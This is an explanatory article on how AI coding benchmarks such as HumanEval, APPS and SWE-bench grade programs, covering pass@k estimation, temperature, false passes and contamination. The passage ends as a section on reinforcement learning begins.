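# Benchmarks for AI code generation: pass@k, test-based grading and contamination

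## How a coding benchmark turns programs into a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of grading the answers. Researchers give the tasks to an AI model, run the programs it writes and report the percentage that work, which lets people compare models. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark of recent years, came out in 2024, and its scores became a standard part of new model announcements, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

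A task consists of a problem statement, a starting environment (anything from an empty file to a codebase of several hundred thousand lines) and the tests that grade the answer. A sample is one program, or one change to existing code, that a model produces for a task. The harness is the software that sets up each task, runs the model on it and grades the result.

### One task from prompt to score

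*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, and Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub. The first task, HumanEval/0, is simple enough to follow from end to end.

The model receives the opening lines of a Python file, which contain the name and inputs of a function, `has_close_elements(numbers, threshold)`, and a docstring, the description programmers put at the top of a function. This docstring describes a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than the threshold, and it includes two worked examples. The model writes the rest of the function. Generation stops when the model begins another function, a class or a top-level statement such as `print`, because otherwise it would keep writing code unrelated to the task.

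The harness runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because nobody has read the code yet and it might delete files or open network connections. Chen and colleagues used gVisor, which puts a layer of emulation between the program and the host machine, and added firewall rules that blocked all network traffic except what the experiment needed. OpenAI's public version of the harness, *human-eval*, disables the line that executes the code by default, so that users have to read a warning before they enable it.

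Inside the sandbox, the harness calls the new function on inputs with known answers. OpenAI's *HumanEval* dataset has seven such tests for this task. In one, the function must return True for the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2 at a threshold of 0.3, because 3.9 and 4.0 are only 0.1 apart. In another, it must return False for the same list at a threshold of 0.05. One wrong answer ends the run, with no partial credit. The result is "passed", "failed" or "timed out". OpenAI warns that some correct programs may fail if the machine runs low on memory.

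One sample per task gives a noisy result, so the example run in OpenAI's instructions draws 200 samples for each of the 164 tasks and grades all 32,800 programs in about 16 minutes. The harness calculates the share of samples that passed for each task, then averages these shares over all the tasks. Chen and colleagues report three tasks on which a sample from the largest Codex model passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which corresponds to 180, 34 and 1 passing programs out of 200. The average for these three tasks is 35.8%, while the model's score over all 164 was 28.8%. The average over all tasks is called pass@1. It is the simplest case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples for a task passes, averaged over tasks.

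### Why graders run the code

Running untrusted programs is a lot of trouble, so for years most researchers avoided it. They compared the model's text with a reference solution, an answer accepted as correct. Some counted only exact matches, while others used BLEU, a machine translation measure that rewards short sequences of words shared with the reference.

HumanEval/0 shows what goes wrong. Its reference solution uses two nested loops to measure the distance between every pair of numbers. A programmer could just as well sort the list and look only at neighbours:

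```python
s = sorted(numbers)
return any(b - a < threshold for a, b in zip(s, s[1:]))
```

These two lines are correct but share almost no text with the reference. Replacing `<` with `<=` in the reference leaves the text nearly identical but makes the program wrong. Given the numbers 1.0 and 2.0 and a threshold of 1.0, it reports a pair closer than the threshold when there is none.

Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for the Codex samples and found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. On four tasks picked at random, the scores of correct and wrong programs overlapped, so no cut-off could separate them cleanly.

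Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found the same failure in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. APPS is a benchmark of introductory, interview and competition-level problems from programming-contest and practice websites. The best model they tested, GPT-Neo, had a BLEU score of 27.1 on introductory problems, 29.1 on interview problems and 29.3 on competition problems, while the share it solved fell from 3.9% to 0.57% to zero. On the two harder levels, GPT-Neo also had a lower BLEU score than a version of GPT-2 that had one twenty-seventh as many parameters and solved about a third as many problems overall.

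A benchmark's oracle is whatever decides whether a program is correct. It can be a set of tests, a comparison with a reference, a proof checker or a human reviewer. Tests are the usual choice because they give all equivalent programs the same result, but they are incomplete because they only cover the inputs somebody thought to try.

### Hidden tests, budgets and partial credit

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) was already grading programs by running them two years before HumanEval. Its system translated pseudocode, a line-by-line English description, into C++, and its dataset held 18,356 programs for 677 contest problems. The paper illustrates why comparing text is not enough with `if (b)` and `if (b == true)`, which mean the same thing when `b` is a true-or-false value.

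SPoC uses visible tests, which a system may run while it works, and hidden tests, which the graders keep back. A program must pass both. Each trial consists of compiling a candidate program once and running it on the visible tests. The main metric, "success rate at B", is the share of test examples in the dataset for which the system finds an acceptable program within a budget of B trials. The best method reached 44.7% with 100 trials, while the system's first guess alone succeeded about a quarter of the time, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

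APPS, with 10,000 problems and 131,777 tests, raised the matter of partial credit. Suppose there are $N$ problems, problem $i$ has $m_i$ tests, and the model's program passes $s_i$ of them. Hendrycks and colleagues reported two figures:

$$\text{test case average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{strict accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of problems with } s_i = m_i}{N}$$

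A program that passes 19 of its 20 tests earns 0.95 of a point under the lenient measure and nothing under strict accuracy. On introductory problems, GPT-Neo passed 14.7% of the tests and solved 3.9% of the problems. On competition problems, it passed 6.5% of the tests and solved none of the problems. Some of that partial credit probably doesn't reflect any progress toward a solution, because a program that always prints "NO" will pass some of the tests for any yes-or-no problem. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the lenient measure because strict accuracy could hide progress while models were weak, but they expected later work to drop the lenient one. Chen and colleagues did so the same year with HumanEval, which has only ever used strict grading.

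HumanEval consists of 164 tasks, all written by hand to avoid problems whose solutions Codex might have seen in training. Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, one of the sources of the APPS benchmark. Each HumanEval task has 7.7 tests on average, but the number varies a lot. HumanEval/34, which asks for the sorted unique elements of a list, has one test, whose input is the example in the docstring. HumanEval/53, which asks for the sum of two numbers, has five fixed tests and a hundred random ones.

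### From single functions to whole codebases

Most programming work consists of changing existing software, and *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from such changes. On GitHub, users report bugs or request features in "issues", and developers respond with "pull requests", proposed changes that a project's maintainers may merge into its code. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the developer's fix. They discarded candidates that would not install or run, and those in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

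For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. The issue averages 195 words, and the codebase averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The model has to produce a patch, which is a list of lines to add or remove. The reference solution, usually called the gold patch, is the one the developers merged. Gold patches average only 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, so a good part of the difficulty is finding the right place to make the change.

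Two sets of tests grade the patch, and the model sees neither. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. The issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on (2*x)/(x-1), and the test calls `kernS` on that expression and checks the answer. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

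A task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a full fix that breaks another feature, and a run that ends without a valid patch all count as the same failure. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. In the original 2023 experiments, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. It had to write each patch in one go, using files selected by a keyword search. Models now usually work through a scaffold, which is a set of tools and a control loop that lets them search the code, run commands and revise their changes before submitting.

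In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench authors released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks chosen from 1,699 that 93 software developers had screened. Three developers reviewed each task, and it was excluded if any one of them found a serious fault in the description or the tests.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 harder tasks. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from startups' private code, and 858 stay unpublished as a check on overfitting. The average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, and the best model at the benchmark's launch, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the public tasks.

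### Wrong verdicts and leaked answers

A false pass is a wrong program that the grader accepts. For example, the `<=` version of HumanEval/0 passes all seven tests because no test result depends on two numbers being exactly as far apart as the threshold. False passes are much more likely when a problem has few tests. GPT-Neo's programs passed on 12 APPS problems that had only two tests each, but Hendrycks and colleagues checked these programs by hand and found that 8 were wrong. They put the false-positive rate below 1%, which is correct as a share of the 886 wrong programs the model wrote for such problems. But someone reading the score needs to know what share of the passing programs were correct, which was only one in three.

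A false fail is a correct program that the grader rejects. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, based on an issue about a setting called `copy` that has no effect. The hidden test checks for a warning that the setting will be removed, in wording that the developers chose in a later discussion. The issue doesn't mention a warning, so a model that sensibly made the setting work would fail.

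A benchmark is contaminated when a model has access to its tasks or answers in a way that changes what the score measures. This can happen in training, or during the run if the model finds the published fix. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the identification number of a task from the web framework Django and a fragment of its description, and asked for the rest from memory. OpenAI reports that the model reproduced the gold patch, which is the developers' fix, including the exact condition they had added. The tests cannot show whether a pass on that task reflects skill, recall or both.

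False passes raise a benchmark score, as contamination normally does, while false fails lower it. A benchmark can have all three problems at once, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

### Where scores stand

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Kadam (2026) reports in *Beyond Passing Tests* that HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python tasks, became saturated before SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified was released in August 2024, when GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it, and took about two years to saturate. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and signs of contamination, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 97.00%, on Vals AI's public leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*.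 Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

A score of 97.00% on 500 tasks means 485 were solved. The next two models solved 482 and 481, and the top seven are within ten tasks of each other. The choice of scaffold can change a score by more than that. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 14 more tasks with mini-SWE-agent (88.6%), a minimal scaffold with only a command line, than with Claude Code (85.8%), Anthropic's own coding tool.

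## What pass@k measures and how it is estimated

Pass@k starts from one number for each task: the probability $p$ that a single sample passes all the tests. A sample fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ independent samples all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and at least one passes with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For a benchmark of $N$ tasks with success probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, the score is the average:

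$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Take the three HumanEval tasks on which a Codex sample passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005:

| $p$ | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

The model solves the easiest tasks within a few samples, so drawing more samples doesn't raise pass@k on those tasks. At large $k$, any further rise in the overall score comes from tasks that the model solves once in a hundred or a thousand tries.

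The probability $p$ depends on the whole setup, not only the model. Singh and Singh (2026) point out in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that changing the resource limit, answer parser or scorer changes the quantity being measured.

Pass@k also assumes that something can pick a working program out of the $k$ samples. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of $k$ samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex they further trained on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose among 100 samples. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) instead gave 44.5%, only about a sixth of that gain. A user who needs every run to work would care more about pass^k, the probability that all $k$ samples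 pass.

### Counting groups of samples

Researchers don't know $p$, so they estimate pass@k from samples. The obvious method is to draw $k$ samples per task and count the task as solved if any of them passes. This is right on average, but each task yields only a 0 or a 1, so the result can vary a lot between runs. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$ of samples per task (200 in their experiments, for $k$ up to 100) and count the number $c$ that pass. They then calculate the fraction of all possible groups of $k$ samples from the $n$ samples that contain at least one pass.

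There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ samples from $n$. A group without a single pass has to come entirely from the $n-c$ failures, and there are $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of those. The estimate for the task is therefore

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose 3 of 10 samples pass and we want to estimate pass@5. The ten samples can form 252 groups of five, and 21 of those groups come entirely from the seven failures. The estimate is $1-21/252$, or about 0.917.

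If fewer than $k$ samples failed, every group contains a pass and the estimate is 1. At $k=1$ the estimate is $c/n$. If no sample passed, the estimate is 0 for every $k$. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, this does not mean that the true probability is zero. For a task with $p=0.005$, 200 samples all fail 37% of the time.

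An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. This estimator is unbiased because any group of $k$ samples chosen before the run has probability $(1-p)^k$ of containing only failures, so the expected share of all-failure groups is also $(1-p)^k$. The groups overlap, so their results are correlated, but correlation does not change the expected value of an average.

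Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. Write $q$ for $1-p$. Exactly $j$ of the $n$ samples pass with probability $\binom{n}{j}p^jq^{n-j}$, and the share of all-failure groups is then $\binom{n-j}{k}$ divided by $\binom{n}{k}$. Since $\binom{n}{j}\binom{n-j}{k}=\binom{n}{k}\binom{n-k}{j}$, multiplying the probability by the share gives

$$q^k\times\binom{n-k}{j}p^jq^{n-k-j}$$

The expected share is the sum of these products for $j$ from 0 to $n-k$. In each product, the factor after $q^k$ is the probability of $j$ passes in $n-k$ samples. These probabilities add up to 1, so the expected share is $q^k$.

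### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

A simpler estimate puts the observed pass rate into the definition, as $1-(1-c/n)^k$. With 3 passes out of 10, this plug-in estimate of pass@5 is $1-0.7^5$, or 0.832. This is the chance of getting at least one pass when drawing five samples from the ten with replacement. Because the same failure can be drawn more than once, the chance is lower than with five different samples.

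There is a puzzle here, though. If the true $p$ is 0.3, the true pass@5 is also 0.832. The plug-in is then exactly right for this run, and the unbiased estimate of 0.917 is too high. But 3 passes is only one of the results that a model with $p=0.3$ could produce:

| Passes out of 10 | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
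| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1.000 | 0.990 or more |
| Weighted average | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

The plug-in estimate is about 7 points too low on average because the curve $1-(1-x)^k$ is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. One pass too many raises the estimate from 0.832 to 0.922, a gain of 0.090, while one pass too few lowers it to 0.672, a loss of 0.160. The estimate is therefore too low on average even though errors in the pass rate cancel out over many runs. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a concave function is never higher than the function of the average.

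Averaging over a whole benchmark doesn't cancel the bias, because it has the same sign on every task. Drawing more samples reduces it, but slowly. With 50 samples instead of 10, the average plug-in estimate in this example rises to 0.818. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not fully close even when $n$ was more than five times $k$. Two laboratories testing the same model could therefore publish different scores just because one drew more samples.

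### Computing the estimate

The binomial coefficients get very large. With 200 samples, $\binom{200}{100}$ is about $9\times10^{58}$, and a program that computes it from factorials needs 200!, a number of 375 digits, which overflows standard floating-point arithmetic. Most of the factors cancel, however:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

For 3 passes out of 10 and $k=5$, the product runs over $i=8,9,10$ and is $\frac{3}{8}\times\frac{4}{9}\times\frac{5}{10}$, or 0.083, as before. Every factor lies between 0 and 1, so nothing overflows. In Python:

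```python
def estimate(samples, passes, k):
    failures = samples - passes
    if failures < k:
        return 1.0
    all_fail = 1.0
    for i in range(failures + 1, samples + 1):
        all_fail *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - all_fail
```

The program has to estimate pass@k for each task separately and then average the results. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks ($p=1$) and never solves the other half ($p=0$). A second sample changes nothing, so pass@2 is 0.5. Pooling all the samples first would give a pass rate of 0.5 and a pass@2 of $1-0.5^2$, or 0.75. Concavity again causes the error, but this time the estimate is too high, because pooling assumes that every task has the same chance of being solved on each try. Hugging Face's implementation of the metric, *code eval*, uses the correct order.

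### The Codex results

Chen and colleagues reported these scores on HumanEval in 2021, when GPT-Neo and GPT-J were two publicly available language models with some code in their training data:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex-679M | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
| Codex-12B | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

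(The abstract of the paper gives 70.2% for Codex-12B with 100 samples, which does not match the 72.3% in its results.)

Codex-12B had a pass@1 of 28.8% and a pass@10 of 46.8%. If all 164 tasks had been equally hard for the model, its pass@10 would have been 96.7%, so the tasks varied a great deal in difficulty. Even with 100 samples per task, the model would be expected to leave more than a quarter of the tasks unsolved.

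### The sampling temperature

These scores also depend on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The software divides the model's score for every candidate token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. At temperature 0, the model always takes the likeliest token. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) explains that each task's $p$ is then either 0 or 1, provided there are no other sources of randomness. Pass@100 is then no higher than pass@1, because all 100 samples for a task are the same program.

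For the 679-million-parameter Codex, Chen and colleagues found the best temperature to be 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. For Codex-S, they used 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. On APPS, they used 0.6 for every $k$ and noted that a lower temperature could have improved their pass@1 results. A pass@k figure is therefore incomplete without its temperature, and comparing two models at the same temperature may favour the one it suits better.

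Chen and colleagues attributed the rise in the best sampling temperature with $k$ to diversity, since higher temperatures give more varied samples and only one has to be right. This can't be the whole explanation. With independent samples and a perfect grader, pass@k for a single task is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the probability that one sample is correct. Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* that this always increases with $p$, so the temperature that gives the highest $p$ is best for every $k$. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can therefore change with $k$ only if tasks respond differently to temperature.

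In one of Jeong's examples, half the tasks are easy and have $p=0.60-0.30T$ at temperature $T$, while the other half are hard and have $p=0.25+0.15T$. Raising the temperature lowers $p$ on the easy tasks more than it raises it on the hard ones, so the best temperature for pass@1 is 0. At $k=10$ the easy tasks are nearly certain to pass and the hard ones matter more, so the best temperature is about 0.67. Going from 0 to 0.67 lowers pass@1 by 5 points and raises pass@10 by nearly 2 points. With other numbers the best temperature falls as $k$ grows, so the Codex pattern is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the metric.

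Real tasks do seem to differ in this way. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the code-generation benchmark LiveCodeBench. With 1,024 samples per task at temperature 0.6, the model solved 32.6% of the tasks at least once. With 1,024 samples at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one sample at 0, it solved 40.0%. The second test used about twelve times as many samples, which could also have raised the score. Wu and colleagues argue that the extra samples were not the cause, because a related model gained nothing on a mathematics benchmark from increasing the samples from 1,024 to 13,312 at a single temperature. Some of their individual cases are weak evidence, though. The model solved one mathematics problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true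 rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 samples would still contain no successes about 14% of the time.

Orly and colleagues measured the effect more finely on four models, typically with 1,500 samples per task at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every task, the success probability had a single peak, at a temperature that varied between tasks. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of $k$. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature for each $k$, so one temperature is usually good enough if it is chosen to suit $k$.

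### Independent samples, and at least k of them

The formula assumes that the samples for a task are independent and have the same chance of passing. If a coding agent reads the error messages from one attempt before making the next, its attempts are not independent. The share of tasks it solves within five attempts may be useful, but it isn't pass@5 in this sense.

The estimator also needs $n\ge k$, since it's impossible to choose ten different samples from five. OpenAI's HumanEval harness skips any $k$ larger than the number of samples. A different formula would not remove this limit. Suppose an evaluation draws one sample per task and half the tasks pass. The model may always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, or it may have a 50% chance of solving each task. Pass@2 is 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, and adding more tasks with one sample each would not distinguish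 the two cases.

Singh and Singh prove that the same problem generally arises for any $k$ larger than $n$ when only the overall distribution of success counts is available. Using public data with 10,000 samples per task, they calculated how narrowly 16 samples per task could have bounded the failure rate at $k=1{,}000$, even with unlimited tasks. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest failure rate compatible with the counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest.

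Researchers who can't draw $k$ samples per task therefore have to make assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a flexible distribution of success probabilities to all the tasks at once. On mathematics and science benchmarks, with 10 samples per task, they estimated the average of pass@1 through pass@60 with an error of 2.86 percentage points, compared with 5.13 for the plug-in estimator. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, also pool information across tasks. Such forecasts can be far off when the assumed distribution doesn't fit. In one case, Singh and Singh found that a simpler model of this kind understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85. When $n$ is at least $k$, Tironi and colleagues recommend the ordinary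 counting estimator.

### Test cases are not samples

A more basic mistake is to run one program and use the estimator with $n$ as the number of tests and $c$ as the number it passes. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programs that each pass 40% of their tests. The one that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and the one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000. Both programs are wrong, and the second scores higher only because it has fewer tests.

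The mistake is easy to miss because the formula still returns a number between 0 and 1. That number is the chance that five tests picked at random include at least one that the program passes, but a correct program has to pass every test. The tests also all examine the same program, so they contain no information about what the model would write on another try.

Treating tests as samples is especially misleading for changes to large codebases, where most tests pass before anyone changes the code. In a five-task trial on SWE-bench Verified, Jiang and colleagues had a coding agent attempt an issue in astropy, an astronomy library. Its patch passed all 644 tests for existing behaviour and failed both tests for the fix. Counting the 646 tests as samples would give this patch a pass@5 of 1.000, the same score an empty patch would get.

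Jiang and colleagues call the error current practice, but they demonstrate it only in the code of their own benchmark, CodeBench. There, the misapplied pass@5 averaged 0.966 for three simulated agents, while the correct calculation, from eight simulated runs per task, gave 0.042. Because the data were synthetic, the size of the gap is weak evidence about published leaderboards. They call the corrected version "reliability@k", although it is ordinary pass@k, which requires only one success among the $k$ runs. A benchmark that collects one submission per task has $n=1$, however many tests it runs, so it can report only pass@1.

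## Reliability, lucky passes and the choice of k

Pass@1 matters to someone who asks for a program once and uses whatever comes back, while pass@k is more relevant if they can make several attempts and tell which one worked. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts work, suits jobs that an agent has to get right every time. Milletarì and Kundu trace this metric to τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools and interact with users.

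If a sample passes a task with probability $p$, all $k$ samples pass with probability $p^k$. To estimate this from $n$ samples with $c$ passes, researchers count groups of $k$ samples, as they do for pass@k, except that every sample in the group now has to pass:

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 3 of 10 samples pass, only 3 of the 45 possible pairs consist of two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 0.067. Squaring the pass rate gives 0.09. This shortcut overestimates pass^k on average because the curve $x^k$ bends upwards, while the matching shortcut for pass@k gives an underestimate.

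*Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares model A, which has a 50% chance of solving each task, with model B, which always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| pass@2 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| pass@10 | 0.999 | 0.500 |
| pass^2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| pass^10 | 0.001 | 0.500 |

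A leaderboard that reports only pass@1 would rank models A and B equal. With ten attempts per task and good tests to check them, model A solves nearly everything, but model B is easier to work with when there are no tests, because its users can learn which tasks to give it.

### Picking the sample that works

Codex-S solved 77.5% of HumanEval problems when the benchmark's hidden tests were used to select from 100 samples, and 44.5% when the model's own log-probabilities were used instead. The first figure used the same tests for selection and grading, so a problem counted as solved if any of its samples passed. A programmer selecting with their own tests would probably get a score between the two, depending on how much those tests overlap with the hidden ones.

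Chen and colleagues give autocomplete as a case without tests, where the user has written a docstring and wants one suggestion. Choosing the sample with the highest total log-probability, instead of the highest average per token, sometimes did slightly worse than choosing one at random. One likely reason is that every extra token lowers the total, which favours short programs whether or not they are correct.

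A high k is realistic when a trustworthy check already exists. Someone rewriting a slow function, for example, can run each candidate against the old version on thousands of inputs and keep the first one whose outputs all match. For a new feature with a vague description and no tests, pass@100 mostly reflects correct solutions that the user couldn't pick out from the other candidates.

### Why a large k rewards rare successes

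Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, a metric that separates how many tasks a model can solve from how reliably it solves them. It is the share of tasks that the model solves with probability at least τ. If model A solves every task with probability 0.5, and model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, then model A's Cover@τ is 1 for every threshold up to 0.5 and 0 above that, while model B's is 0.5 at every threshold above zero.

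Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. Start with one task that has success probability $p$. The derivative of $1-(1-\tau)^k$ is $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$, so

$$1-(1-p)^k=\int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau$$

The integral adds up the weights $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ for every threshold that the task reaches. Averaging over all the tasks then gives each threshold's weight multiplied by the share of tasks that reach it. Writing $G(\tau)$ for Cover@τ:

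$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

These weights add up to 1 and form the Beta(1, k) distribution. At $k=1$ they are all equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As $k$ grows, more of the weight falls on thresholds near zero. At $k=10$, 65% of it lies below a threshold of 0.1. At $k=100$, 63% lies below 0.01 and more than 99% lies below 0.05. Pass@100 is therefore almost the same for a task that the model solves one time in ten as for a task that it solves every time.

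Pass^k has the mirror-image weights, $k\tau^{k-1}$. At $k=10$, 65% of the weight lies above a threshold of 0.9.

Dragoi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with several reinforcement learning algorithms and tested the resulting models on unfamiliar kinds of mathematics problems. Two of the models had almost the same pass@1, 17.9% and 18.0%. The first solved 22.7% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, compared with 20.3% for the second. But the second solved 15.4% of the problems in at least four-fifths of its attempts, compared with 12.0% for the first.

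Cover@τ needs many samples, because a task with a solve rate near the threshold can easily land on the wrong side. If a model solves a task 75% of the time, at least 8 out of 10 samples will pass in about half of all evaluations, and the task will then wrongly count towards Cover@0.8.

### How false passes add up

All of this treats a pass as a correct program. Suppose instead that a sample is correct with probability $r$, and that a wrong sample gets through the tests with probability $f$. Assume too that the tests never reject a correct program. A sample then fails only if it is wrong and the tests catch it, which has probability $(1-r)(1-f)$, so

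$$\text{measured pass@}k=1-\left[(1-r)(1-f)\right]^k$$

Here is what happens when 2% of wrong programs get through, for a task the model never solves and for a task it solves once in 200 tries:

| k | Never solves: true | Never solves: measured | Solves 1 in 200: true | Solves 1 in 200: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.183 | 0.049 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.867 | 0.394 | 0.920 |

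A flaw that adds two points to pass@1 adds 87 points to pass@100 on a task the model cannot do at all.

Sampling until something passes doesn't help the user either. A program that passes is correct with probability $r/(r+(1-r)f)$, which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. For the task the model solves once in 200 tries, that probability is only 20%.

In practice, $f$ varies a lot between tasks. The same program usually gets the same test result every time, so $f$ is the chance that a wrong sample is one the tests miss. This chance is close to zero where the tests are thorough and high where they have an obvious gap, so a large k inflates the score mainly through the tasks with gaps.

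Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on real models. They accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then checked those programs for correctness with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. On HumanEval+ they drew at least 200 samples per task from each model.

Weaker models wrote more incorrect programs that passed the tests. For many of these models, the accepted programs were correct less often than a single, unchecked sample from GPT-4o. Resampling could not close that gap, because it only produces more accepted programs of the same quality. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks analysed, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

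Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computing was free. With a penalty of 10, the best limit under their theoretical model was zero attempts for almost every language model.

It seems odd that a limit should help, since each sample is independent of the ones before it. The reason is that failed attempts are evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues work this out for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, with 58% of tasks easy (87% of samples correct) and 42% hard (13% correct), and with a quarter of wrong programs getting through:

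| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed | Chance that the task is hard | Chance of a correct pass | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the user should stop after two attempts.

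The best limit on attempts varies between models. For the Code Llama models, false passes increased much more slowly with the number of attempts, so more attempts were worthwhile when false passes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. These models and tests date from 2024 or earlier, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any model whose wrong programs sometimes pass the tests. A proof checker avoids it because it doesn't accept wrong proofs.

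### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The choice of k is also central to a dispute about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. This raises pass@1 in coding and mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

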